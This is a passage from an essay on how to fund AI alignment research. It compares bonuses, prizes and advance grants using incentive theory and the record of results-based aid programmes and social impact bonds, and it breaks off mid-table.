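The same calculation works for other measures. In the last row of the table, the researcher can also raise the score with a useless trick that takes as much effort as real work.

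| What the score counts | Gain under the best bonus | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of work, in the right proportions | 12.5 | 100% |
| Both kinds of work, equally | 12.25 | 98% |
| Measurable work only | 4.5 | 36% |
| Measurable work and the useless trick, equally | 2.25 | 18% |

In this example, weighting the two kinds of work wrongly loses very little of the gain, but leaving one out loses almost two-thirds of it. Clist, drawing on Baker's later work, describes the mismatch as an angle between the mix of actions that best serves the goal and the mix that raises the measure most. The share of the gain that a contract can secure here is the square of the cosine of that angle. For a score that counts only *a*, the angle is about 53 degrees and its cosine is 0.6, so a contract can secure 36% of the gain.

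These figures seem to favour a broad verdict by experts over a precise benchmark that covers only part of the goal. But they assume that the researcher can predict the score and doesn't mind risk. A panel's verdict is harder to predict, so many researchers would want extra pay for the uncertainty. Delaney also warns that entrants who can guess the judges' tastes may try to impress them instead of improving the work, which is another version of the useless trick.

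### When the researcher cares about the goal

The example so far assumes the researcher does nothing without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom reject that assumption, because people on a fixed wage often work willingly up to some limit. Many alignment researchers also want the research to succeed for its own sake. Suppose a researcher on fixed pay cares *m* times as much about the value as the funder does, with *m* between 0 and 1. The researcher then chooses *a* = 3*m* and *b* = 4*m*, and the gain is 25*m* − 12.5*m*².

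At *m* = 0.2 the gain is 4.5, as much as the best bonus on *a* produces with an indifferent researcher. At higher values of *m*, fixed pay does better. Even modest concern for the goal can beat a well-designed bonus, because it motivates both kinds of work, while the bonus rewards only one.

But this compares two different people, and the funder could also offer the bonus to the researcher who cares. In this example, effort on *a* does not make *b* harder, so a bonus raises *a* without changing *b*. The best bonus is then 3(1 − *m*) per unit, which adds 4.5(1 − *m*)² to the gain.

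| Share of the value the researcher cares about (*m*) | Gain on fixed pay | Gain with the best bonus on *a* as well | Added by the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |

When the costs are separate, a bonus still helps a motivated researcher, but the benefit shrinks quickly as *m* rises. Specifying and checking results also costs money, and if that cost is 0.5, or 4% of the best possible gain, the bonus is no longer worthwhile once *m* exceeds two-thirds.

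The table also partly supports funders who concentrate on choosing people. A funder who replaces a researcher at *m* = 0.2 with an equally able one at *m* = 0.5 gains 4.9 on fixed pay, while the best bonus for the original researcher would add only 2.9. This assumes that the funder can recognise commitment, which is difficult when every applicant has a reason to claim it. Clist points out that paying for results attracts whoever produces the measured result most efficiently, and those people may care less about the donor's wider aims.

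A bonus can do harm when measurable and unmeasurable work compete for the same time. Suppose a researcher has 25 hours a week and the value of the work is 3√*h*₁ + 4√*h*₂, where *h*₁ is the hours spent on measurable work and *h*₂ the hours spent on unmeasurable work. Because of the square roots, the first hours on either task are worth the most. A researcher who shares the funder's priorities spends 9 hours on measurable work and 16 on the rest, for a value of 25.

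Now the funder adds a bonus that triples the researcher's private weight on measurable work, from 3 to 9. The researcher then spends about 21 hours on measurable work and 4 on the other task. The value falls to about 21.8, so the funder pays more and gets 13% less. Since the researcher had no more hours to give, the bonus could only move hours from one task to the other.

The same example works with research teams in place of hours. Delaney worries that a large prize could draw people away from more important work, and in a field with a fixed number of able teams, it would do so in the same way. If a prize instead attracts newcomers who would otherwise have built commercial software, it adds effort, and the first example describes that case better. Much of the disagreement about prizes therefore depends on how many entrants would have worked on alignment anyway.

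Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest some ways to limit the damage. An employer can put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, then offer strong incentives only in the first. An alignment funder could pay a contractor on delivery of a verification device and pay a separate team fixed salaries to study deception. Employers can also restrict outside work, which Holmstrom and Milgrom find most useful where performance is hard to measure. A full-time fellowship that forbids other paid work protects a researcher's time without requiring anyone to score the research.

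### Shared goals and core funding

Dijkstra applies similar reasoning to aid. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a principal doesn't need to offer a bonus to an agent who has the same objective. Dijkstra expects public bodies and charities to share a donor's goals more often than companies do, but is less sure about individual teachers and health workers. Recipients who already want children to learn mostly lack money rather than a reason to try, so conditional payment doesn't give them what they need.

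Dijkstra's alternative is core funding, which supports an organisation's work as a whole or a government's general budget. Core funding also lets recipients change their methods, which advocates of outcome payments present as one of the main attractions of their approach. Narrow project grants can lead a researcher to carry on with a failing technique because a funder approved it, which is a good argument against such grants. A researcher with a salary for several years can abandon the technique just as quickly as one competing for a prize, and still has an income while looking for a better idea.

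Outcome payments have more to offer when the funder and the recipient have different goals. Dijkstra finds them most promising for persuading companies to supply poor people with services such as energy or water, where few steps separate the work from the result and the result is easy to measure. But a recipient who doesn't share the funder's goal also has more reason to game the measure. Clist describes the same tension. Outcome payments suit recipients who partly share the donor's aim, because those who fully share it don't need the contract and those who hardly care about it will look for the easiest way to raise the number.

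This is one reason Clist concludes that payment by results beats more traditional aid only in a "relatively small" domain. Clist asks for a good, verifiable measure of something continuous that the donor cares about. The recipient should be likely to undervalue the improvement, have a reasonable chance of achieving it and not worry too much about the uncertain payment. The donor must be able to design the contract and enforce it within a reasonable time. A company that builds verification devices could meet all these conditions. A small nonprofit that studies deception in models would probably lack a good measure, and it might also worry too much about the uncertain payment.

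Clist bases this judgement mainly on theory and a few studies, and accepts that payment by results is the best choice in some settings. The aid programmes of the past two decades provide a fuller test.

Clist also notes that donors often turn to payment by results because the recipient knows more than they do about how to achieve the goal. Ironically, to write a good contract the donor has to know how people might distort the measure, how long results will take and what price is high enough. An alignment funder who offers $1.2 billion for automating circuit tracing needs good answers to all three questions, while one who pays the salaries of a promising interpretability team can leave some of them open and learn from the team's first year.

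Funders who pay in advance still influence what people do, because they decide whom to fund next. Clist borrows the term "strategic ambiguity" from the economists Bernheim and Whinston, who argued that parties are sometimes better off leaving a contract vague. Suppose a donor wants a country to be better governed. Every indicator has a flaw, and a government required to hold elections could hold sham ones. If the donor instead bases future aid on a broad judgement of how the country is run, the government can't tell which indicator to manipulate, and its best response is to govern better. This works only if the donor judges well and makes new awards regularly.

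Renewing an alignment grant works much the same way. The funder looks at a year or two of work, talks to people who know it and decides whether to continue. In its recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving says it has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, has spent more than a decade watching what they achieved, and has access to private information about grantees. Such information can cover the unmeasured parts of a researcher's work, which prize rules would have to leave out.

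### The advocates' reply

Advance grants can also create distorted incentives if researchers work to win their next one. The worked examples make fixed pay look better than it may be, because they assume that a researcher without a bonus divides effort exactly as the funder wants. Real researchers also want status, publications and jobs. In *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* (2026), the funding platform Manifund worries that AI safety can feel like a "cutthroat tournament" for grants, jobs and fellowships. One commenter on Delaney's post thought that prestige would be the main attraction of an annual safety award, with money as an extra.

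A bonus can correct an existing distortion. Measurable work may bring little prestige if it consists of repeating other people's experiments or maintaining software tools. Suppose the researcher with 25 hours therefore gives it a private weight of 1 instead of 3. Without a bonus, the researcher spends about 1.5 hours on measurable work and 23.5 on the rest, for a value of 23. The bonus that triples the private weight raises it to 3, which restores the ideal split and the full value of 25. This is a gain of 2, compared with the loss of 3.2 that the same bonus caused with a well-motivated researcher.

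*Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) gives this reply formal support. It models workers who respond to career concerns, meaning the wish to impress future employers, as well as to pay, and finds that a more distorted measure may sometimes call for a stronger monetary incentive. To apply this result, an alignment funder would need to know which useful work researchers currently neglect because it does little for their careers, and then find a way to measure it.

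Advance grants also reward people who write good proposals. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, points out that an applicant has to diagnose what the field needs, design a project and make the case for being the right person to run it. Someone who would run a project very well may be poor at working out which project the field needs. Kim would have specialists in field strategy diagnose the problem and design the project, so that the grantmaker only has to judge whether the applicant can carry it out.

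Kim's proposal would improve advance grants rather than replace them, but it counts against simply backing talented people. One of the winning essays in Manifund's contest also challenges the San Francisco habit of "fund people not projects". Its author argues that strategy and execution require largely different skills and can be done by different people.

Grantmakers have blind spots as well. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* says organisations such as Coefficient Giving have a strong record of starting careers and organisations that would not otherwise have existed, but admits that they miss good opportunities because they have too few staff. Outsiders can't easily check that record, because some of the evidence is private. One critic argues that grantmakers from a research culture may appreciate research proposals more readily than others, that friendships with researchers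 may subtly bias them, and that major funders lack safeguards such as written scoring rubrics. When a single funder provides more than half the money, its blind spots affect the whole field.

A prize would be open to people whom a grantmaker had overlooked, but someone would still have to choose the target. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, the essay behind the plan to have experts define and price outcomes, accepts this. It cites as a precedent the pneumococcal vaccine commitment, which it estimates cost one or two million dollars to draft, about 0.1% of the sum at stake. Such careful preparation is sensible, but a committee could still choose the wrong target and misdirect every team that enters, whereas a grantmaker who misjudges a researcher wastes only one grant.

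Advocates of paying for outcomes can also propose tying only a small part of funding to them. Clist cites the economist Derek Neal's argument that some reward for measured performance is worthwhile even when the measure is poor, provided that none of the agent's activities is harmful and the agent does not already share the principal's goals. Clist adds that people feel losses more keenly than gains, so putting even 5% of a budget at risk could change behaviour considerably.

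The example with 25 hours supports the same conclusion. If the bonus raises the private weight on measurable work by only 20%, the funder loses about 0.1 of the 25 on a researcher who already had the right priorities and gains about 0.4 on one who neglected measurable work. A funder who can't tell which kind of researcher it has could reasonably offer that bonus. But this argument supports tying only a modest part of a grant to results. A $100 million prize is supposed to change what people work on, so its sponsor would need to be much surer of the target.

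## What results-based aid achieved

If a clinic starts to earn a fee for every birth, more women may give birth there, either because the staff work harder to earn it or because the clinic can now afford medicines and a second midwife. Many evaluations of payment by results can't separate these explanations, because they compare places that joined a scheme with places that got nothing extra. A funder choosing between outcome payments and advance grants needs a comparison in which both groups receive similar amounts of money but only one group's money depends on results.

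### The same money with and without the condition

The best tests of this kind come from health care. Since the late 2000s, donors have put more than $2.5 billion into projects that pay clinics in low-income countries partly according to the services they deliver. *Improving Effective Coverage in Health*, a 2022 World Bank review of these projects by de Walque, Kandpal and colleagues, gives an example from Nigeria. A clinic there might earn $12 for each birth, $1.20 for an antenatal visit and $0.80 for a fully immunised child. It would also get its own budget and control over how to spend it, which clinics in centralised health systems usually lack.

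In Cameroon, Nigeria, Rwanda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, the trials also included clinics that received money regardless of results, with the same freedom over spending as the clinics paid for results. De Walque and colleagues pooled the data and found that both groups had often improved more than clinics that carried on as before. But across ten measures of care for mothers and children, paying for results added a gain only in births at health facilities. This was true even where the clinics with unconditional funding had received much less money.

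Births also carried the highest fee on the Nigerian list, ten times the fee for an antenatal visit, so the size of the fee may explain the exception. Alternatively, a fee may work mostly by showing staff which services matter to the people in charge, as evidence from Argentina and Nigeria suggests. If so, a health ministry could perhaps send the same message more cheaply, without the outside checks that can take up a third of a programme's administrative costs.

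The fees may have done so little because effort was not the main problem. In antenatal consultations observed in five African countries, health workers carried out only 50 to 60% of the steps in the World Health Organization's essential protocol. De Walque and colleagues divided the missing steps into those the worker didn't know about, those the clinic lacked the equipment for, and those the worker could have done but skipped. Skipped steps made up at most a third. De Walque and Kandpal discuss this finding in an LSE interview, *Improving effective health coverage* (2022), saying that about two-thirds of the causes of poor care are unrelated to workers' effort. A midwife can't test urine without test kits, even for a fee. In Cameroon and Nigeria, the projects improved stocks and equipment more than staff's use of them, and staff skipped some steps more often than before.

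A broader review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, reached a similar but less certain conclusion. *Paying for performance to improve the delivery of health interventions* (Diaconu, Falconer and colleagues, 2021) included 59 studies, 17 of which compared payment by results with another approach, usually similar funding that did not depend on results. In these comparisons, tying money to results made little or no difference to patients' health. It may have improved the quality of the services that earned payments, by up to 40% for antenatal care. Its effect on births in health facilities ranged from a 9% fall to a 23% rise. Diaconu and colleagues rate this evidence as low-certainty, so the true effects could easily be substantially different. None of the 17 studies reported whether the payments had distorted other work, so the fairest comparisons do not test the multitask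 objection.

Two comparisons with conventional aid are more favourable. In one, DFID paid non-profit clinics in northern Uganda for their scores on a set of clinical measures. These clinics achieved 50% of the available points, compared with 20% for conventionally funded clinics in a nearby region (Clist, 2018, *Payment by results in international development*). But DFID did not assign the regions at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

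The other comes from El Salvador, which took part in the Salud Mesoamerica Initiative, a results-based aid scheme for the poorest parts of Central America and southern Mexico. The initiative and each government paid half the cost of a project, and a government that met its targets received a further 25% to spend on health as it chose. Dijkstra reports that preventive care for mothers and children rose by 42% in the Salvadoran municipalities under this scheme and by 20% in those with conventional aid, both relative to municipalities with only national funding. The gains came from extra staff and new facilities, not from higher productivity among health workers, which suggests that the reward changed the priorities of national officials. The condition seems to have mattered more here than in the clinic trials, perhaps because a health ministry can hire midwives and build clinics instead of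 relying on existing midwives to work harder.

### What the wider reviews found

Reviews that count every kind of study tend to be more positive. Duvendack's *Payment-by-Results for health interventions in low- and middle-income countries* examined 81 studies and found that positive and significant effects outnumbered the rest. About 60% of this evidence concerned outputs, such as the number of vaccinations given, and 28 of the studies had a high risk of bias. DFID published an earlier version as *Semi-systematic review to understand Payments-by-Results mechanisms in developing countries*. In its cover note, DFID asked for more research comparing payment by results with other ways of paying for the same thing, and warned that programme teams probably underestimate the cost of checking results.

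Dijkstra's review kept 48 of 867 sources. Of those 48, 29 were about health and five about education. The effects were mixed, and the more successful schemes often look weaker when examined closely. Eight of the sources analyse a single programme in Tanzania, which increased two of the eight services it paid for, and those gains shrank over time. Under a scheme in Afghanistan, the number of paid-for services rose, but the increase was not statistically significant. The scheme cost $1,241 per year of healthy life saved, more than three times the estimated limit for good value there, and 23% of the cost went on checking results.

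Clist's review covers fewer programmes in more detail. By 2016 DFID was running 19 results-based programmes worth £2.2 billion, with about 30% of the money tied to results. Clist examined the eight UK-funded programmes with usable evaluations. The costs below cover whole programmes, including money not tied to results.

| Programme | Cost | Who earned the money | What for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gavi, 2010–16 | £936m | Governments | Vaccination rates |
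| Girls' Education Challenge, 2011–17 | £355m | Charities | Test results and attendance |
| Health Results Innovation Trust Fund, 2010–22 | £114m (UK share) | Health facilities | Mainly the number of procedures |
| Health care in northern Uganda, 2009–16 | £100.5m | Non-profit clinics | Clinical performance scores |
| Education in Rwanda, 2011–15 | £97.5m | Government | Pupils sitting exams; teachers' English |
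| Reproductive health in Pakistan, 2012–17 | £38.5m | Charities | Three counts of services |
| Education in Ethiopia, 2012–15 | £27.4m | Government | Pupils sitting and passing exams |
| Employment Fund in Nepal, 2010–15 | £13.5m | Training providers | Trainees in work after three and six months |

Clist found no evidence that the programmes produced fundamentally more innovation or gave recipients more autonomy. The programmes succeeded about as often as other aid projects. The sample may make them look better than they were, because it leaves out programmes without an evaluation, such as a malaria scheme in Tanzania that DFID ended after suspicions of fraud.

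Nepal's Employment Fund had some of the best results. Its training raised the share of young people in non-farm work by 15 to 16 percentage points, and average monthly income rose by about 72%, from a very low base. But the evaluators compared the whole project with no project, so good training with ordinary funding might have done just as well.

### Where the measures failed

Clist analyses each programme with a framework from the earlier work with Verschoor. The framework groups the conditions that theory sets for a good contract by whether they concern the measure, the agent or the principal. The principal, for example, has to commit for long enough and refuse to pay when the agent misses the target.

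The quality of the measure matters most in this framework. Clist describes it as the ratio of signal, the part of a measure that reflects the donor's goal, to noise, which is everything else that affects it. A donor should want a high ratio. In the article's summary table, Clist states the opposite, that payment by results is more attractive with a "low signal/noise ratio". This must be a slip, since Clist later treats a low ratio as the mark of a poor measure. Dijkstra makes the same mistake when describing outcomes as weak evidence of effort.

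Gavi's vaccination scheme shows that a measure can become less reliable once money depends on it. From the scheme's third year, Gavi paid countries $20 for each child vaccinated above a baseline number, using governments' own records. Those records had been reliable before, but governments tended to report too many vaccinations once the records determined payment. Researchers compared the records with household surveys that had no effect on payment and found that Gavi was paying too much for the progress made.

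Vaccination rates rose, but apparently not because of Gavi. Clist cites a regression discontinuity study, which compares countries just below and just above a cut-off, in this case a national income of $1,000 per person. These countries are otherwise similar, so if Gavi's support for poorer countries worked, vaccination rates should be higher just below the cut-off. The researchers found no robust effect. Their method can't show what Gavi achieved in much poorer countries, and it tests Gavi's support as a whole rather than the payment condition alone. A 2016 paper for Gavi's board suggests that the condition did little, because most of the performance money went to countries that already vaccinated over 90% of children.

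The school programmes in Ethiopia and Rwanda paid the governments for each additional pupil who sat an exam, much as Birdsall and colleagues had proposed. Pupils can sit an exam without learning anything, so Ethiopia also earned money for pupils who passed. But Ethiopian examiners set the pass mark so that roughly the same share of pupils passes each year, however much the pupils know, so the pass rate should not have risen. It rose sharply in 2014/15, apparently because the exam agency had changed its statistical method, and DFID paid for the increase.

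Rwanda's government had suggested a payment for improving teachers' English. Comparing the test scores meant little, because the later test differed from the earlier one and different teachers took it under different conditions, but DFID paid for that improvement too. More pupils completed school during the programme, but the evaluators found no consistent effect of the payments. This finding is more reliable than most, because their statistical model very accurately predicted data that they had not used to build it.

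In Pakistan, DFID paid charities for the quantity of reproductive health services they provided. Late in the programme, evaluators found that similar areas outside it had improved as much or more on most indicators. This surprised DFID, which had been tracking the figures it paid for and had seen encouraging results in the programme's own data, its progress against targets and an independent mid-term review.

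Dijkstra describes an even wider gap between measure and goal in Ghana, where four donors and the government rewarded districts for good administration, such as publishing accounts and holding meetings. The average score rose from 45% to 82% between 2008 and 2013. But across 216 districts, the scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with a separate index of public services. Officials in one district held meetings that interested nobody, and officials in another wrote minutes for meetings that never took place.

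### Where evaluators looked for gaming and did not find it

Despite these cases, most of the evaluators who looked for deliberate gaming in the eight programmes found no sign of it. The strongest evidence is from Zimbabwe, where the Health Results Innovation Trust Fund paid clinics for some services and not others. Evaluators checked whether staff had neglected the unpaid services, as the multitask model predicts, and found no decline in any they examined. However, the payments did little to improve the paid services. An incentive too weak to attract effort to one task will not draw much away from another, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of larger payments.

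Good design can also remove the incentive to choose the easiest cases. Training providers in Nepal might have preferred recruits who would easily find jobs anyway, but the fund paid more for disadvantaged trainees, and its evaluators saw no obvious evidence that providers had selected recruits this way.

Dijkstra summarises a review of 117 studies of health schemes. Seven studies reported harm to activities the schemes did not pay for, and seven reported gaming or false figures. These numbers are small, but few studies looked for either problem. Clist considers the more common danger to be a measure that was never close enough to the goal, as in Ethiopia, because it can rise without any cheating or any progress towards the goal.

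### Who bore the risk, and who was free to act

In the Girls' Education Challenge, 15 of the 37 projects had 10 to 20% of their cost at risk, according to Duvendack. A charity that missed its target would lose that whole amount, and one that exceeded it would earn a bonus. The charities paid much more attention to whether girls were learning, which some described as a "step change", but they also became more cautious. Head offices worried about the money, and one organisation called it a "sword hanging over our heads". Project staff told researchers that they were very motivated to help the girls anyway.

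Governments responded less, even to much larger sums. In some of Gavi's agreements, an entire multimillion-pound payment depended on results but still seemed too small to matter to the government. In Ethiopia, many regional officials and head teachers did not know about the programme. Clist also found charities, health workers and governments facing rules too complicated to be worth understanding for the money on offer.

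Some schemes left recipients worse off. Faults in the trust fund's scheme in the Democratic Republic of Congo cut health workers' take-home pay by 34% on average. Dijkstra reports a randomised trial there in which staff worked harder to attract patients and lowered their fees, but fewer patients came. People may have taken the lower fees as a sign of worse care. The clinics lost income, and staff became less motivated and less satisfied with their work. In Zambia, by contrast, evaluators found large gains in motivation, perhaps because health workers who felt undervalued appreciated the recognition.

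Recipients were also slow to get the freedom they had been promised. Charities in the Girls' Education Challenge still needed approval to change milestones, outputs or budgets, and some found the process too slow to be worth using. DFID had added payment by results to its usual procedures instead of replacing them. Under the trust fund, clinics in Argentina, Afghanistan, Cameroon, Zambia and Zimbabwe did gain more control over their own affairs. But in the World Bank's trials, clinics that received unconditional money got the same control, so donors can evidently grant it without paying for results.

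Donors also found it hard to withhold money. In a survey of 46 staff working on education at five aid agencies, 60% said they tended to change the indicators when recipients missed them. The European Union did withhold money from Rwanda's finance ministry over missed targets, but sometimes gave it as project aid to the ministry responsible for the sector. As Dijkstra points out, that ministry then gained from missing its targets.

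### Small and big payment by results

Clist thinks two versions of payment by results make sense. Small payment by results adds a modest incentive to an already well-designed project to draw attention to a bottleneck. Big payment by results, which the early advocates had in mind, offers a large reward for an outcome and gives the recipient enough time and freedom to discover how to achieve it.

| | Small | Big |
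|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Weak | Strong |
| Measure | Simple and fairly good; can be an output | Excellent; should be an outcome; can be complex |
| Checking results | Has to be cheap | Can be expensive |
| Typical recipient | Charity or company | Government or company |
| Freedom to change plans | Helpful | Essential |
| Length | Can be short | Long, with repeated payments on one measure |
| Donor's ability to withhold money | Less important | Essential |

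The evidence for the small version is mixed. It had some success in Uganda, Nepal and parts of the trust fund, but it only adds costs to a badly designed project. Clist found no real example of the big version and concluded that schemes between the two do worse than traditional aid. The school programmes in Ethiopia and Rwanda had weak measures and incentives, and ended before anyone could learn much from the payments.

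Advocates can fairly say that donors have never properly tried results-based aid. Clist calls this accurate but naive, because donors struggle with long commitments, delegation and refusing to pay under every form of aid. That seems right about aid ministries, but it is less clear that it applies to a private foundation, which has no taxpayers to satisfy and can leave money unspent for ten years.

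### Three trade-offs in choosing an indicator

A more patient donor would still have to choose what to pay for, and Dijkstra identifies three trade-offs in that choice. One is between results the recipient can control and results the donor ultimately wants. A government can raise school enrolment quite reliably, but children who enrol may learn little. The problem is somewhat smaller in health, because giving birth in a clinic is probably more strongly linked to surviving than enrolling in school is to being able to read.

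Donors also want to spend their budgets on schedule, and demanding targets make spending hard to predict. They therefore tend to choose easy targets, which give recipients little reason to improve. This pressure is greatest between governments that depend on each other, while donors find it easier to refuse payment to a company. But paying for procedures and outputs instead of final results does not guarantee predictable spending. The World Bank and other donors supported a school programme in Nepal that tied payment to 84 indicators. Most concerned procedures or outputs, and learning accounted for only 0.1% of the money. Even so, Nepal met many of the indicators late or not at all, partly because it was moving responsibility for schools from 75 districts to 753 local governments.

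The last trade-off is that a payment large enough to change behaviour may also be large enough to tempt people to cheat. This risk is most serious when the work has many parts and its quality is hard to observe, as in teaching and medicine.

Paying for results is easier when the results chain is shorter. In Zambia, a Swedish-funded scheme paid four companies to connect homes to off-grid electricity, and they had made 145,000 connections by September 2019. In a later survey, 83% of customers said their quality of life had very much improved, but 36% had experienced problems with the service, most of which remained unsolved. A company paid for a connection has less reason to care what happens afterwards. Dijkstra also cites a World Bank comparison of water, energy and health projects, in which 85% of those that paid for outputs met their objectives, compared with about 57% of conventional ones.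 This is encouraging, although it compares different projects and shows only whether each met its own targets.

### From clinics to research teams

A research funder could copy the World Bank's comparison. Suppose it offers alignment teams a £200,000 bonus for achieving a result, and several succeed. The bonus made a difference only if similar teams given an extra £200,000 unconditionally would have achieved less. The funder could test this by using a lottery to decide which grant winners are offered the bonus and which get the unconditional money. With 60 projects, as in the Alignment Project's first round, the test would probably detect only a large difference.

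The finding about effort should also apply to alignment research. A researcher may be held back by a lack of computing time, access to the newest models or a good idea, just as a midwife may lack test kits. A promise of money next year helps only if somebody will lend against it. Small alignment nonprofits also have much in common with the charities in the Girls' Education Challenge, which were already motivated and could not easily afford a loss. Those charities responded to a modest risk by choosing safer plans. Given Gavi's experience, no funder should base a research team's reward on figures that the team supplies and nobody checks.

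Luck weakens the comparison, because it affects a research team's income much more than a clinic's. Suppose 400 women live near a clinic and each has an even chance of giving birth there. If the clinic is paid $12 a birth, it can expect about $2,400, and this will typically vary by about $120, or 5%, through chance. A research team with a one-in-ten chance at a £1 million prize can expect £100,000 on average, but the typical deviation is £300,000, or three times as much. The clinic's income follows its efforts fairly closely because it is paid for hundreds of births, while the research team gets one attempt and could earn nothing for excellent work.

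Repetition also lets both sides learn. A donor that sets the wrong fee for antenatal visits can see what happened and correct it the next year, and a clinic can try a new approach and see how its income changes. Large payment-by-results schemes depend on this learning. But a research result usually comes only once, because after one team has shown how to detect a certain kind of deception in a model, the funder has no reason to pay for the same discovery again.

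Clinics also deliver services that doctors already understand. A donor can estimate how many lives a vaccination programme will save and set a price accordingly, while an alignment funder may have to choose which result to pay for before anyone knows whether it is possible or would help. Routine safety work, such as repeating published experiments or running an established test on each new model, is more like vaccination. Funders could reasonably try a small payment per verified result for that work.

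The disappointing record of results-based aid is weaker evidence against open prizes. Donors mostly chose which governments, charities and clinics to fund first, and then changed how they paid them. The evaluations therefore provide little evidence about whether a large reward would attract capable people the funder had never met, which is one of the main hopes for prizes in alignment research.

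## What social impact bonds achieved

A social impact bond moves the risk of failure from the charity to investors. That could help organisations like those in the Girls' Education Challenge, which grew cautious when their own money was at risk. It could also help small alignment nonprofits that could not easily afford a loss either.

### How the money moves

Suppose a charity needs £1 million to help 1,000 unemployed people, and investors provide all of it upfront. The local council, as outcome payer, promises £6,000 for each person who keeps a job for six months, up to 200 people. It also spends £60,000 on legal and financial advice and £80,000 on an evaluation.

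| People who keep a job | Council pays investors | Investors' gain or loss | Council's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | £1.2m | +£200,000 | £1.34m |
| 100 | £600,000 | −£400,000 | £740,000 |
| 0 | £0 | −£1m | £140,000 |

An advance grant would cost the council £1 million in every row. The bond protects the council from paying for failure, but investors charge for that protection. If the programme either succeeds fully or fails completely, investors need a five-in-six chance of success to break even. At those odds the council would pay an average of £1 million for outcomes, plus £140,000 for advice and evaluation. A careful funder might evaluate a grant too, so not all of the £140,000 is specific to the bond.

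On average, then, the council pays more than it would with a grant, unless the investors are willing to lose money or the bond makes the programme work better. As with results-based aid, most evaluators have compared providing a service with providing none, so their results provide little evidence on whether the bond improves the programme.

### Four early bonds

| Bond | Target | Measured result | What investors received |
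|---|---|---|---|
| Peterborough prison, England, 2010 | Reconvictions down 10% in one group of prisoners, or 7.5% overall | Down 9% overall | Their money back, plus about 3% a year |
| Rikers Island jail, New York, 2012 | Returns to jail down 10% | No reduction | Nothing from the city; a guarantee covered $6m of the $7.2m lent |
| Preschool in Utah, 2013 | Children at risk avoid special education | 109 of 110 avoided it in the first year | About $267,000 for that year |
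| Educate Girls, India, 2015 | 79% of out-of-school girls enrolled; 5,592 units of learning gain | 92% enrolled; 8,940 units | Their $270,000 back, plus 15% a year |

Peterborough was the world's first social impact bond. Investors put £5 million into support for men leaving prison after sentences of less than a year, who then got no official supervision on release. The first group had 8.4% fewer reconvictions than similar men from other prisons. This missed the 10% target, so investors had to wait for the combined result across groups. A national reform of probation ended the bond before a planned third group could take part. The evaluation is good evidence that the support helped, but a grant to the same charities might have helped just as much.

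The bank Goldman Sachs lent the money for a course of therapy for 16- to 18-year-olds at the Rikers Island jail. The evaluators compared the participants with earlier groups of young people at the jail and found no benefit, so the city paid nothing for the results. Goldman Sachs lost $1.2 million. Bloomberg Philanthropies, the charity of the city's mayor at the time, had guaranteed most of the loan and lost $6 million. Advocates count this as a success for the financing even though the therapy failed, but philanthropy bore most of the risk, as it would have with a grant.

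The Utah bond's contract assumed that every child with a very low score on a vocabulary test would need special education if they did not attend preschool. There was no comparison group to check this. Early-education researchers soon objected that many of these children would never have needed special education, partly because some were still learning English. If only half of the 110 low-scoring children would have needed it, the programme prevented at most 54 cases, but the outcome payer paid for 109. The result therefore does not show whether the preschool programme or the financing worked.

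Educate Girls, a charity that enrols girls in school and teaches basic reading and arithmetic, had the strongest evaluation of the four, a randomised trial that compared learning in villages with and without the programme. After two of the three years, the charity had reached only about half of its learning target. It then changed its teaching and far exceeded the target in the final year. Defenders of impact bonds often cite this recovery, and the outcome contract may well have prompted it. But the trial measured the effect of the teaching, not the effect of the contract, because no villages received the same programme under a grant. A grant funder who paid for the same yearly tests would also have seen that the children were falling behind.

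### The Life Chances Fund against its plans

England's Life Chances Fund produced much more evidence. It ran from 2016 to 2025 and used about £70 million from central government to top up what councils and other local bodies paid for 29 projects. The projects ranged from keeping children out of care to finding work for people with severe mental illness, and each had to include a social investor. The government now calls such contracts "social outcomes partnerships".

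*Achieving outcomes* (Outes Velarde, Grennan and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. By September 2024 the projects had worked with 54,213 people, and central and local payers had spent £125.8 million of a possible £162.6 million on outcome payments. Investors had supplied £27.4 million, or about 22p for each pound of those payments. They could supply so little because payments for early results helped cover the cost of later work. Their money therefore served mostly as working capital, and they risked losing much less than the services cost.

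Each project named a primary outcome and a best-case target for it. On average, projects reached 88% of that target, but the range was very wide. The performance chapter, which the government also published as *Life Chances Fund final report* (2026), lets readers compare what projects achieved with what they earned.

| Project | Primary outcome | Achieved | Share of target | Share of maximum payment |
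|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid Project | Children move from residential to foster care | 16 of 79 | 20% | 9% |
| Fostering Better Outcomes | Children stay out of residential care | 9 of 30 for a month; 3 of 22 for two years | 22% | 94% |
| Mental health employment, Enfield | Job starts | 88 of 181 | 49% | 97% |
| The Skill Mill | Young offenders do not reoffend for a year | 203 of 230 | 88% | 98% |
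| Kirklees Better Outcomes Partnership | People enter or continue work, education or volunteering | 1,817 of 1,386 | 131% | 101% |

The Pyramid Project is the clearest case of a payer avoiding the cost of failure. There were too few foster carers for children with complex needs, so the payers spent £1.1 million instead of a possible £11.3 million. But investors had put in only £600,000. Most of the difference went unspent because the placements never happened.

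In Enfield, the project reached only half its target for job starts but earned almost the maximum payment, because the target was much higher than the number the payers had agreed to fund. The project had little reason to revise a target that did not affect its income. The evaluators also considered its results good compared with similar services. Elsewhere, some projects lowered their maximum payment midway, which made it easier to earn a high share of it. Outes Velarde and colleagues warn that, for reasons like these, results against targets are not an objective measure of impact.

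The records are also uncertain. A dementia service in Hounslow aimed to avoid 300 hospital admissions. It reported avoiding 620 (207% of its target) on its final form, but the official payment database shows 180 (60%). Outes Velarde and colleagues suggest that the project may have stopped entering results once it reached a payment cap. The project received its full payment of £810,000.

Payers also bought many things that count as outputs in a results chain. The Kirklees project, the largest in the fund, received £22.6 million to help adults who needed support to live independently.

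| What the payment was for | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
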